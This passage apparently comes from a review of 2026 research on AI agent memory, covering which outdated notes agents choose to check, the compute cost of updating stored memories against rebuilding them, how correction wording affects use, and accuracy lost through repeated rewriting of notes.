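Even when links are missing, an agent can check its notes against their sources, but it may not have time to check them all. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested which notes an agent chooses to check. The agent took over six notes about a business with falling sales and could look up the sources of only two. One note said that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the company should not use it again. The note's source dated from day 31, and a new record withdrew the ban on day 68, but nobody updated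 the note.

The agent chose its two checks on day 76. On day 79, a competitor cut its prices again, and the agent had to decide whether to offer the discount. If it had looked up the source of the ban, it would also have received the newer record.

Six Claude and GPT models looked up the ban's source in only 20% of runs, while choosing two notes at random would have reached it a third of the time. In 77% of the runs where the ban had been withdrawn, their decision was consistent with the outdated note. The problem was the choice of what to check, since the agent followed the newer record in all 32 runs where its own choice led it there. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two checks with the ban's source, decisions that followed the newer record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

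The note's firm wording seems to have discouraged checking, apparently because it made the matter look settled. When Nakayashiki removed the ban and the bad result from the note, agents looked up its source in 67% of runs. Showing the date of the latest source record beside every note had no clear effect, but it helped to add a sentence telling the agent to prioritize notes that limit one of the options under consideration. In a related test with three such notes, this sentence raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150.

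That result is probably too favourable, because the outdated ban applied to the most tempting option. If the outdated note had been about something else, the same sentence could have directed the agent's checks to bans that were still in force. The 77% also applies only to outdated notes. The real proportion of withdrawn bans is unknown, but if it were one in ten and agents behaved the same way, outdated bans would affect about 8% of decisions.

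Giving agents more checks also reduced the problem. With four checks for six notes, they looked up the ban's source 89% of the time, but an agent with hundreds of notes could rarely check two-thirds of them.

### Correcting a memory or rebuilding it

Some systems save a model's processed form of a document so the model doesn't have to reread it for every question. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) compared ways of keeping such memories current, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. For one kind of memory, which requires training, Shepard added 13 patient records one at a time. Some updates also repeated training on the older records.

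| Update method | Cost of the last update, compared with a fresh build | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | None | 35.0% |
| New record only | About 7% | 37.5% |
| New record and half of the older training data | About 50% | 51.8% |
| New record and all of the older training data | About 106% | 52.5% |
| Fresh build | 100% | 46.4% |

The update that used the least compute was almost useless, because the memory lost older material as new material was added. Repeating half of the older training data preserved accuracy with half the compute of a fresh build. Differences of less than about ten points are unreliable, so the table doesn't show that updating works better than rebuilding. The experiment also added new records without changing old facts, so it is better evidence about how much compute it takes to add knowledge than to correct it.

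In a separate test, Shepard left an outdated text or its saved form in place and added a correction stating the new fact beside it. The test used only questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used the correction about a third of the time when it was the only update, and 9% of the time when it was one of 512.

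Wording made a large difference. When a lone correction repeated the question it answered, the model used it 93% of the time, but it also adopted a false answer in the same format 88% of the time. This wording also requires the writer to guess what users will ask. A stronger model might use plain corrections more often, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

### When rewriting adds errors

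Notes in ordinary language need no training, so an agent can rewrite them often and with little computation. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tracked notes through repeated rewriting and found that they became less accurate. For the model Gemma, one measure of error rose from 8% when it first wrote the notes to 70% by the fourth round, and another rose from 16% to 78%. In one example, rewriting changed a woman's plan to build an academy into a statement that she was already building it.

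*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that summarised their experience of earlier tasks. The summaries could help at first, but performance fell as the agents kept revising them, sometimes below that of agents with no memory. The original experiences were sound, because the agent had either solved the tasks or received the correct solutions.

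Systems can avoid some of this damage by keeping the original note and working out its status each time an agent needs it, as Tether does. When Wang and colleagues instead saved the blanked conclusions permanently, the share of failed items that agents published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because the model that wrote later notes treated the blanks as information from the conversation.
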